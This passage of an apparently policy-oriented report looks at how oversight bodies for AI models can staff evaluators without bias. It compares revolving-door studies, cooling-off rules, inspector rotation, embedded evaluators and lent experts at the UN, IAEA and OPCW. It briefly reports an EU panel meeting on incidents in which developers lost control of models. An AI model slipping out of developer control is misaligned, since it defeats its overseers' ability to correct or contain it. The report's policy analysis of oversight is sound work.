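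Examiners also favoured firms that could have hired them but did not. They were 5 percentage points more likely to approve applications from other firms in their future employer's ZIP code.

These results might have an innocent explanation. An examiner could, for example, happen to see good applications from a firm, approve them, and then apply to work there because she was impressed. Three other findings make this less likely:

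- The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners and weakest in recessions.
- Examiners who later left were more lenient towards firms near their old university, which is often where they went on to work. Examiners who stayed at the patent office weren't.
- Later patents cited the favoured patents 21–27% less often, which suggests that examiners had let weaker applications through.

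The evidence for leniency is strong, but it doesn't show that the patent office would be better off if it stopped examiners from joining law firms. Tabakovic and Wollmann point out that the prospect of a law firm job may attract talented people to the office and make them work harder, and their study can't be used to weigh those benefits against the bias.

### What companies get when they hire a regulator

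Another way to test the theories is to look at companies after they hire a former official. Shive and Forster did this for American financial firms in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017), using executives' employment histories from 2001 to 2015. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose an average of 0.6% relative to its industry. Investors may have expected either favours or better management.

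The firms' later behaviour suggests better management. In the quarter after the hire, the firm-specific part of share price volatility fell by about 7.5% of its average level, and the firm borrowed less relative to its size. Neither happened when firms hired executives without regulatory experience or people from an agency that didn't regulate them. Shive and Forster also found little sign that firms received fewer penalties in the two years before or after the hire. They could only see penalties the agencies had made public, so they conclude that any favours were at least not flagrant.

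If the study's finding carries over to AI, a company that hires a former model evaluator might become safer, a benefit of rotation that critics of the revolving door tend to leave out. But the study covers top executives, who can change how a firm is run. An engineer who returns to a team of 200 has much less influence.

### Which of these jobs is most like testing AI models

*The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) argues that the revolving door covers different practices with different effects. That seems right, and the differences between the jobs explain much of why the studies disagree.

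| | SEC trial lawyer | Patent examiner | AI model evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may hire her later? | Law firms that defend companies against the SEC | Law firms that file applications | AI companies |
| Whom does a tough decision hurt? | The law firm's client | The law firm and its client | The AI company itself |
| Who sees her work? | Opposing lawyers, the court and often the press | The applicant and a busy supervisor | Colleagues and the company; the public only if the body publishes |
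| What did the main study find? | Mostly tougher | More lenient | No study yet |

The people who may hire an SEC lawyer see her work, and they want someone who is hard to beat. A patent examiner who rejects an application, by contrast, mainly creates work for the firm that filed it. A supervisor has to sign off on the examiner's decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe this as mostly a formality.

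The prospect of an industry job probably makes an AI evaluator try harder when she attacks a model's safeguards, because a successful attack shows a skill that AI companies hire for. But someone also has to decide whether a weakness is serious enough to delay a release. This work is more like examining patents, because a strict judgement costs the company money and does little to show the evaluator's skill. An oversight body could reduce the risk of lenient judgements by having rotating experts find the problems and permanent staff decide how serious they are.

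Recusing an evaluator from tests of her former employer's models would only partly prevent bias. Patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might have hired them, and for an AI evaluator those firms could include every company whose model she tests. The leniency at the patent office was strongest when firms were hiring heavily, as AI companies are now.

A testing body would struggle to detect a bias of this size in its own records because it would have far fewer decisions than the patent office's million. Suppose that evaluators who later join industry pass 70% of models and the others pass 60%. The body would need about 350 decisions from each group to have a good chance of noticing the difference, which would take more than 17 years at 40 tests a year. It would therefore have to prevent the bias before it had enough data to measure it.

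Some of the disagreement between studies comes from what they measure. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) also studied SEC lawyers but found evidence of leniency. From 2014, a rule limited what higher-paid SEC staff could do after leaving. The lawyers it covered then increased their enforcement activity, which suggests that the prospect of an outside job had been holding them back. deHaan and colleagues measured how hard lawyers pressed existing cases. Both findings could be right if lawyers who hope to leave start fewer cases but fight hard in the ones they do bring.

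Kalmenovitz has also reached the opposite conclusion, in work with Duchin and Wang. They found that regulators who moved between government and industry seemed to be building competence and reputation rather than doing favours. Economists haven't settled the question, even for financial regulators.

### Where AI officials have gone

There is hardly any systematic data for AI. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?*, published in October 2026, looked at 27 former chief AI officers of US federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This slightly eases the worry that people use short government jobs to move into different, much better-paid careers. But the sample is small, and chief AI officers mainly manage how their own agencies use AI. Few of them decide anything that an AI company would want to reward.

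Individual moves are easier to find. Greg Barbaccia, the US government's chief information officer, was returning to the software company Palantir, according to Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley's *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (2026). Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Watchdogs also collect such cases, as in Beaty's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). A list of people who joined the industry can't show what share of officials did so, or whether any of them had been lenient beforehand.

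An oversight body could fill this gap with little effort by publishing how many technical staff leave each year and how many of them join a company whose models the body has tested.

### Cooling-off rules

A cooling-off period bars former officials from certain jobs or contacts for a time after they leave a post. The main American rules, in section 207 of Title 18 of the US Code, mostly restrict contacts. If an engineer at the US testing centre works on the test of a particular model, she may never represent anyone else before the government on that matter. For a year after leaving, senior officials also may not contact their old agency on anyone's behalf to influence its decisions. For the most senior officials, the ban on lobbying lasts two years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Branch Service and the “Revolving Door” in Cabinet Departments*.

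These rules hardly affect an engineer who goes back to building models. She can start at a rival company the day after she leaves, and can advise its lobbyists as long as she doesn't contact the agency herself. The one-year rule probably wouldn't cover her anyway. It applies only above a threshold of base pay ($172,400 in 2021), not counting the supplement for expensive areas, and a GS-14 evaluator's base pay is well below that. If the centre used its special pay powers to offer her more than $200,000, the rule would apply.

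Until October 2025, Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments advised on the jobs that ministers and the most senior officials took after leaving government. Critics complained for years that it couldn't punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government then abolished it and gave its work on civil servants to the Civil Service Commission, and its work on ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on standards. Departments still handle most applications from less senior staff, who would include nearly all model testers.

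The British rules go further than the American ones. For up to two years after leaving, a civil servant may need approval for a new job, and the department can impose a waiting period or conditions. She needs approval if, for example, she has seen commercially sensitive information about her new employer's competitors. Someone who has tested several companies' unreleased models would therefore need approval to join almost any AI company. The main weakness is again enforcement, because the rules aren't statutory.

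EU officials must tell their institution about any new job they plan to take within two years of leaving. If the job relates to their work in the previous three years and could conflict with the institution's interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Senior officials normally may not lobby their former colleagues for a year after leaving. The Commission also applies the notification rule to contract staff who have handled sensitive information, and the EU AI Office is filling most of its new posts with contract staff.

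The British and European approach makes more sense for keeping experts from taking secrets to a new employer, because it considers what the person knows and where she is going. The American rules were written with lobbyists in mind. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, explains that a waiting period works against lobbying because a person's connections lose value over time. But an engineer can be valuable to a company without ever speaking to her old agency.

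### Whether the rules put people off

The main argument against cooling-off periods is that they deter good people from taking the job. Kalmenovitz and colleagues tested this using payroll records of 22 million federal employees from 2004 to 2021. If people care about being free to move to industry, some should try to stay just below the salary at which the one-year cooling-off period applies.

Salaries bunched just below the threshold for post-employment restrictions at 33 agencies, including the SEC and several banking regulators. Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that 49% of staff at those agencies give up about $6,400 a year to stay under the threshold. The SEC was exempt from the rule until 2013, and its salaries started to bunch only after that.

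The people who held back earned more promotions and bonuses than their colleagues early on, but fewer as they approached the threshold. A drawback of the rule is therefore that some of the most able staff avoid senior posts.

The effect on recruitment looks much smaller. Kalmenovitz and colleagues built a model of the federal workforce and used it to simulate different rules.

| Change to the one-year rule | Supply of staff | Leniency towards industry |
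|---|---|---|
| Extend it to two years | Falls by 0.13% | Falls by 0.5% |
| Abolish it | Rises by 0.2% | Rises by 1.7% |

For an oversight body that recruits 50 people a year, a fall of 0.13% means losing one recruit about every 15 years. That loss would be negligible, but the benefit is small too. Both effects are small partly because staff can avoid the rule by keeping their pay down.

These results don't apply to a rule that would keep an AI engineer out of her old job. The simulated rule restricts whom a former official may contact but lets her earn a full salary. Six months without pay would probably deter many more people. According to Kalmenovitz and colleagues' summary of earlier studies, restrictions had little effect on state utility regulators and state legislators but a significant effect on congressional staff.

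An AI oversight body should therefore avoid tying its rules on returning to industry to salary or rank. It could tie them to access instead, and pay experts who have to wait before returning because they saw the inner workings of a rival's model. The rules would then give experts no reason to turn down a promotion. A few might turn down access, but the body would at least know about that when it assigned the work.

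### Moving inspectors before they get too close

Rotation can also protect independence. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They work among the plant's staff, so they notice things a visiting inspector would miss, but they may also start to see the plant's problems the way its managers do. The commission's long-standing policy is therefore to move them after at most seven years.

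The inspector goes to another plant, not to a job in the industry, and she works for the commission throughout. This kind of rotation addresses familiarity without giving her a new employer to please. The drawbacks are that her family may have to move and her successor has to learn a complicated plant from the beginning.

Seven years would be far too long in AI, where it would cover about 21 generations of models at the rate Tarassenko gave. An 18-month tour would still let an evaluator follow several models from training to release. She could rotate through five companies for seven and a half years without returning to any of them.

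In the United States, state and federal agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks, on a schedule fixed in advance by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) used this rotation as a natural experiment. Each bank faced the same rules under both agencies, so any regular change in its rating when the examiners switched had to come from the examiners. According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, the study covered banks with assets under $10 billion from 1996 to 2010.

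Agarwal and colleagues reported in an early version of the paper that federal examiners downgraded banks about twice as often as state examiners did. Banks that state examiners treated more leniently were more likely to end up in serious trouble.

State regulators seem to have been lenient because they cared more about the local economy and had fewer staff and less money. In a 2013 version of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the revolving door as a cause. Lucca and colleagues add that state regulators who rated banks more harshly lost more staff to the private sector, the opposite of what we would expect if regulators traded leniency for jobs. An AI oversight body could similarly be lenient with a company that its government sees as a national champion, even if none of the body's staff wanted to work there.

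Alternating examiners revealed the leniency but didn't cure it. Problems can also go unaddressed when two agencies share supervision. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites the collapse of Washington Mutual, where two federal regulators coordinated so badly that neither acted decisively.

Having two bodies take turns testing a company's models would work less well for AI than it did for banks. Each body would test three models in two years, far too few to tell whether one that reported few problems was lenient or had tested safe models. It would be better for both to test the same model separately and write down their findings before comparing them. That would cost twice as much, but each comparison would check the testers' work as well as the model.

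### Evaluators inside AI companies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to put evaluators inside AI companies, and cites bank supervisors as the precedent. He proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process and finished models. He made this one of five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026).

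In October, Anthropic brought in six people from the nonprofit evaluator METR and gave them company equipment, office space and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in certain categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified, as Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

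Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The American government is less strict with Tech Force, whose managers can keep their shares while they serve. But an evaluator's organisation can depend on a company even if none of its staff own shares.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026) announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. That is an average of at least $200 million a year from each company, more than twice the British institute's annual budget. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, which gives it a reason to stay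 on good terms with AI companies.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't do what a bank supervisor does because it has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies (which METR itself discloses), and Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last point is the most serious, since a bank can't turn its supervisor away and a nuclear plant that locked out its inspectors would be breaking the law. METR's staffing is also thin, with six evaluators for a company of about 5,300 people.

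But METR publishes its work, which gives the arrangement one advantage over much government testing. Its staff have a reputation to protect and an audience that can judge their work, so they are closer to the SEC lawyers than to the patent examiners. The US testing centre has far more authority, but it has stopped publishing its research.

Legislation could give evaluators a legal right to work inside AI companies, paid for with public money or a levy on all the companies. It would also need to address where evaluators work afterwards. Someone who has spent 18 months inside Anthropic is an obvious person for Anthropic to hire, and both sides will know that from the first week. American banking law already bars a senior examiner who has had continuing responsibility for a particular bank from taking a job there for a year after leaving the agency. The same rule would usually bar an AI evaluator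 from only one company, or two if they had recently moved between companies, and they could work anywhere else straight away.

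## Experts lent to international bodies and networks

Governments can also borrow experts from one another, or pool them in an international body. This appeals most to countries with no leading AI company and few specialists. A company usually sells the same model everywhere, so Kenya, Canada and France have little reason to each build a full team to test it. Each could instead lend a person or two to a shared team.

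International bodies like borrowing experts because their budgets are tight. The IAEA, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, had 1,335 regular professional posts in June 2025, and 199 of them were vacant, up from 144 two years earlier. The IAEA's *Staffing of the Agency's Secretariat* (2025) attributes the increase to budget constraints that delayed recruitment. An expert whose government pays her salary still costs such a body something, but much less than a regular employee.

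But the lender is now a government, which may want its own country's AI company to pass or a foreign competitor to fail, or may simply want to know what the body has found. The government may also be one of the members that fund and govern the body, so the head of the body will hesitate to send one of that government's experts home.

### Officials on loan to the European Commission

The European Commission borrows "seconded national experts" from EU governments. Its *Vacancy Notice for a Post of Seconded National Expert*, for a job in the EU AI Office starting in 2026, sets out the terms. The expert's home administration continues to employ and pay her, and she stays in her national social security system. The Commission may add allowances, except in the cost-free version of the scheme. The posting lasts two years at first, and the Commission's general rules normally allow extensions up to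 a total of four.

An expert's employer must normally be a public administration or an intergovernmental organisation. The Commission can make exceptions for public agencies, universities and independent research institutes, but not for companies, so the scheme can't bring in an engineer from an AI company. Candidates apply through their country's diplomatic mission to the EU, and the Commission ignores direct applications, so each government chooses whom the Commission may consider.

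While in Brussels, the expert owes the Commission loyalty and confidentiality and must avoid conflicts of interest, but her home ministry still pays her salary and decides on her next promotion. This matters little in the advertised job, which mostly involves promoting AI use and coordinating policy with national governments, because knowing one of those governments well is an advantage. It would be a serious problem in the AI safety unit if she had to help decide whether to fine a company that her ministry had spent years supporting.

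### The AI Act's scientific panel

The EU's panel of 60 scientists avoids that problem because its members serve as individuals. They keep their other jobs, mostly at universities, and advise the AI Office and national authorities part-time. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced their appointment on 1 June 2026. Their terms last two years, and the Commission can renew them.

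More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon won a seat. That is about 17 applicants per seat, at an institution that has struggled to fill full-time technical posts. The prestige probably helped, as did the chance to serve without moving to Brussels or giving up a salary.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) set up the panel. Under its independence rule, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 10 Independence, impartiality and objectivity* (2025), members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. They may not take instructions from anyone, and they sign a declaration of confidentiality before they start. They must also declare their interests and update the declaration when their circumstances change.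 The European Commission (2025) promised to publish these declarations on its website, which is more openness than the American system requires of ordinary evaluators.

The AI Office can ask panel members to help identify systemic risks, decide which models the strictest rules should cover, or develop evaluation methods. The panel can also send the Office a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk. For each task, the panel's chair and secretariat pick a lead author and contributors, taking account of expertise, conflicts of interest and security. Springlex's *Preamble Recitals* says that members should receive adequate pay for tasks the Office requests. The panel has also dealt with urgent matters. According to the European Commission, it held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

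The panel gives the AI Office independent judgement, but the ban on company ties excludes people with current inside knowledge. The nationality rules narrow the choice further. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that every EU and associated country gets at least one member, which fills about half the seats. At least 80% of members must come from those countries, leaving at most 12 places for the rest of the world. No country may have more than three members, so Americans can hold at most one seat in 20.

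All 60 terms also end in mid-2028. If the Commission replaced most of the members then, the panel would lose nearly all its experience at once. Renewing half the members for a second term would give the panel a staggered membership from then on.

### How the United Nations came to depend on free staff

The best-documented case of governments lending staff on a large scale, and of other governments objecting, comes from the United Nations in the 1990s. The UN called these people "gratis personnel". It had long accepted some, such as interns and junior experts on aid projects, without much controversy. Then governments began lending people for the UN's central work. By 31 October 1996 there were 442 of this newer kind:

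- 141 in the peacekeeping department, mostly military officers;
- 112 in the special commission that was disposing of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction;
- 87 at the war crimes tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda;
- about 65 in humanitarian affairs, and the rest spread across other offices.

The Secretary-General's explanation, as summarised by the United Nations (1997), was that the Security Council and the General Assembly kept giving the organisation new tasks while its budget shrank, so managers filled the gaps with whoever governments offered. Some activities could no longer have continued without these people.

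The UN had little control over these people. Most remained employees of their governments, and the UN usually accepted a government's nominee without checking the person's background or qualifications. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but it didn't apply to people on loan. Many signed undertakings that imposed similar duties, while others had no agreement with the UN at all.

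Governments paid about $12.5 million a year in salaries for the 124 military officers they lent to UN headquarters, and the UN spent about a third of that amount on their offices, equipment and travel. The UN asked these governments to pay a 13% charge towards such costs, but some refused, arguing that they were already doing it a favour.

### Why poorer countries objected

About 80% of the lent staff came from developed countries. The United Nations' *Summary Record of the 50th Meeting* (1997) reports a statement by Tanzania's representative, Mwakawago, on behalf of China and the 132 developing countries of the Group of 77. He said that only one of the 63 lent posts at the two tribunals had gone to someone from a country in the group. Developing countries had contributed thousands of peacekeeping troops, he added, yet were apparently considered unable to supply people to plan the missions.

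Mwakawago insisted that the group was criticising the system, not the individuals. A poor country couldn't afford to keep an officer in New York, so rich countries could in effect buy extra influence. Some rich countries were also pressing hardest for budget cuts, then lending people to do the work the UN could no longer pay for.

Pakistan's representative pointed out that all 56 staff in one logistics division of the peacekeeping department were on loan. Several speakers were troubled that when the UN asked governments for candidates for ordinary vacancies, some had said they would rather lend people. Cuba was the harshest, concluding that certain states were using loans to infiltrate the Secretariat and obtain sensitive information.

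The lenders had a reasonable defence. The Netherlands, speaking for the EU, said that the UN had recruited too slowly for the new tribunals, and that their prosecutors could not have achieved their early results without borrowed investigators and lawyers. The United States argued that only serving officers had up-to-date military expertise, much as people now argue for borrowing AI engineers. It also praised lent staff for taking what they had learned about the UN back to their own governments, which is close to what Cuba was complaining about.

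### The 1997 decision and its effects

On 15 September 1997, the UN General Assembly adopted *Gratis personnel provided by Governments and other entities* (1997) without a vote. The resolution states that lent staff are no substitute for staff the UN recruits itself, and that the UN should not seek them for financial reasons. It allowed two exceptions. The UN could borrow people for a limited time to do very specialised work for which it had no expertise of its own, once the budget was approved. It could also borrow them for urgent help with a new task until the Assembly decided how much to spend on it.

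The United Nations' *Phasing out the use of gratis personnel in the Secretariat* (1997) counted 204 lent staff on 1 November, 130 of them in peacekeeping. The Secretary-General warned that removing them quickly would seriously endanger the peacekeeping department's work, and gave the department until the end of 1999 to phase them out.

The fall from 442 to 204 looks faster than it probably was. The second count didn't include the Iraq inspectors, and the UN had moved most of the humanitarian staff into the older, uncontroversial category. Those two changes could account for nearly three-quarters of the difference.

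When the Assembly's budget committee approved the resolution, Belgium, speaking for the EU, worried that the phase-out might disrupt the Iraq commission (United Nations, 1997). A worse problem emerged in early 1999, when American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's inspections to spy on Iraq. The body that replaced the commission hired its inspectors as UN staff. Governments could infiltrate the commission without lending it experts, but its reliance on a few governments for people and equipment left it badly placed to resist them.

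### Cost-free experts at the nuclear agency

The IAEA, which the UN resolution doesn't cover, still accepts experts from governments. According to the IAEA's *Member States Support Programmes*, 24 national programmes help its inspection department with money, equipment or people. The first began in 1977. The American programme is still recruiting "cost-free experts", whom Brookhaven National Laboratory's *International Safeguards Project Office* defines as people with a skill scarce among the agency's staff, for a task that its budget can't cover. The scarce skill fits the UN's exception for specialists, but the budget shortfall is the financial motive that the General Assembly ruled out.

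The IAEA's arrangement is safer than the UN's old one mainly because of how it employs people. In the usual American version, the agency hires experts on fixed-term contracts, and the United States reimburses the full cost. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *International Atomic Energy Agency Cost Free Expert (CFE)* (2018) explains that they have nearly the same benefits and legal immunities as regular officials. In less common versions, the experts' government pays some or all of their salary directly. Experts serve for at least two years and need five to ten years' relevant experience.

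Cost-free experts also usually work in support divisions. They train inspectors to use measuring equipment, develop statistical methods, or write software for remote cameras. Some analyse satellite images, which is more sensitive because inspectors may never ask about a building that an analyst overlooked.

The lending government still has influence under this system. The agency defines each job, but the United States decides which ones to fund and normally considers only American citizens for them. A government could, for example, pay generously for work on satellite images of its rivals and leave less interesting tasks to others. This gives it less influence than it would have if its own employees ran a department.

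### Seven years and out at the chemical weapons inspectorate

Governments that lend experts usually want them back, but an international body can also require its own staff to leave. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which calls itself a "non-career organisation", limits nearly all its professional staff to seven years.

One purpose of the limit is to share jobs among countries. Posts keep opening up, so nationals of countries with few staff get another chance. The argument came up again in 2023, when some members opposed letting the organisation rehire former staff because they were concerned that it would further disadvantage under-represented regions (Gordon and Ward Neiman, 2023, *Report by the Co-Facilitators on the Tenure Policy*). Regular turnover presumably also brings in fresh knowledge and stops officials from becoming too comfortable, though these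 benefits are harder to measure.

In 2023, 35 inspectors reached the tenure limit, and 21 of them were team leaders, according to the OPCW's *Rehiring of Inspectors* (2024). This came at a bad time, because the pandemic had left junior inspectors with fewer inspections to learn from.

Members have responded with exceptions. The OPCW (2011) described an early one as "a one-time measure, which does not set a precedent for the future". Three more kinds followed:

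| First agreed | Who benefits | How long they can serve | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Former inspectors, if nobody else suitable is available | Up to three years | 20% of inspector posts |
| 2023 | Current staff, in exceptional cases | One year at a time, up to three | 10 posts |
| 2025 | Former staff, normally after three years away | A second seven-year term | 20 posts |

The first row shows the terms that members renewed in 2024. The OPCW (2023) limited the extensions to functions or projects that needed continuity, and the OPCW (2025) let former staff compete with other candidates for selected posts.

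The OPCW's experience suggests that a seven-year limit does more harm than the formula in the section on temporary service implies. By that formula, with the same six-month gap between holders, a post would be productive 87% of the time under a seven-year limit, compared with 60% under a two-year term. But the formula counts all trained inspectors as equally useful, which seems badly wrong for team leaders. An inspectorate that replaced everyone every two years would have almost nobody fit to lead a difficult inspection.

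The members have kept the limit anyway, so they evidently value turnover. An AI inspectorate could keep most of the benefit by limiting the terms of specialists and exempting a core of team leaders. It could also copy the idea of bringing people back. A chemical weapons inspector may lose some skill during three years away, but an AI evaluator who spends those years in industry will return with newer knowledge and new conflicts of interest.

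### What AI institutes have shared so far

AI oversight bodies have tested models together much more than they have lent staff. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 followed in July 2026. Members of the international network have also run shared exercises, starting in November 2024 with Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone can download. Later exercises tested models in several languages and tested AI agents. The network has also produced a guide to best practice.

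Most plans for visiting staff have yet to be carried out. The American and British institutes agreed in April 2024 to enable transfers of experts, but neither appears to have published how many people have moved, for how long or to do what. Some transfers may have happened without being announced. The few known moves between the British institute and the EU AI Office were ordinary job changes, with no post to return to. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists collaboration with similar institutions worldwide among the Office's tasks, but this is not evidence of an exchange.

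Institutes can share tests more easily than staff. Two institutes can run the same questions on a public model and compare its answers without anyone's permission. A Japanese evaluator visiting the American centre would need access to its systems, perhaps a security clearance, and probably the consent of each company whose unreleased model she might see. Those companies may have agreed to share their models only with the American government.

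### Designing an inspectorate for several countries

If the network's members set up a joint body to inspect AI companies, it should employ all its evaluators itself, as the IAEA does with most American cost-free experts. Better still, governments could pay into a common fund, so that no evaluator's salary depended on a single government. Pakistan proposed similar trust funds in the 1997 debate. Such a fund would also let countries that can't afford to lend anyone put forward candidates.

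The body would need to limit each country's share of every team as well as of the whole staff. The UN's 442 lent staff were few compared with its total workforce, but they filled an entire division. In a team of four, a limit of one person per country would prevent any country from filling the team. A stricter rule could bar evaluators from inspecting companies based in their own country, but most leading companies are American, so it would keep American evaluators out of most inspections.

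Experts still on a government's payroll could build tests and train colleagues, while the body's own staff decide what the results mean. This separation would be less protective than at the IAEA, because design choices in an AI test, such as its limit on computing, strongly affect the result. The body's staff would have to check those choices.

Weapons inspection is also a poor model because governments made chemical and nuclear weapons themselves and so have plenty of people who understand them, whereas few of the AI network's members have anyone to lend who has trained an advanced model. An international AI inspectorate would still have to recruit from the companies, so its rules on shareholdings, confidentiality and returning to a former employer would matter as much as its rules on nationality.

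An AI evaluator's inside knowledge would also be long out of date by the seventh year, while a nuclear inspector's knowledge of how uranium behaves would still be accurate. Nuclear inspectors can often compare a measurement with a declared quantity, but AI evaluators usually have no such number, so a lenient report is harder to tell from an honest one.

The largest difference between the IAEA and the AI network is legal. The IAEA has 180 member states, and its inspectors enter nuclear plants under agreements that governments have signed. The AI network has ten members, not including China, and has no right to inspect anything. An inspectorate built on the network would have to persuade American companies to open their unreleased models to foreign evaluators while their Chinese competitors faced no inspections.
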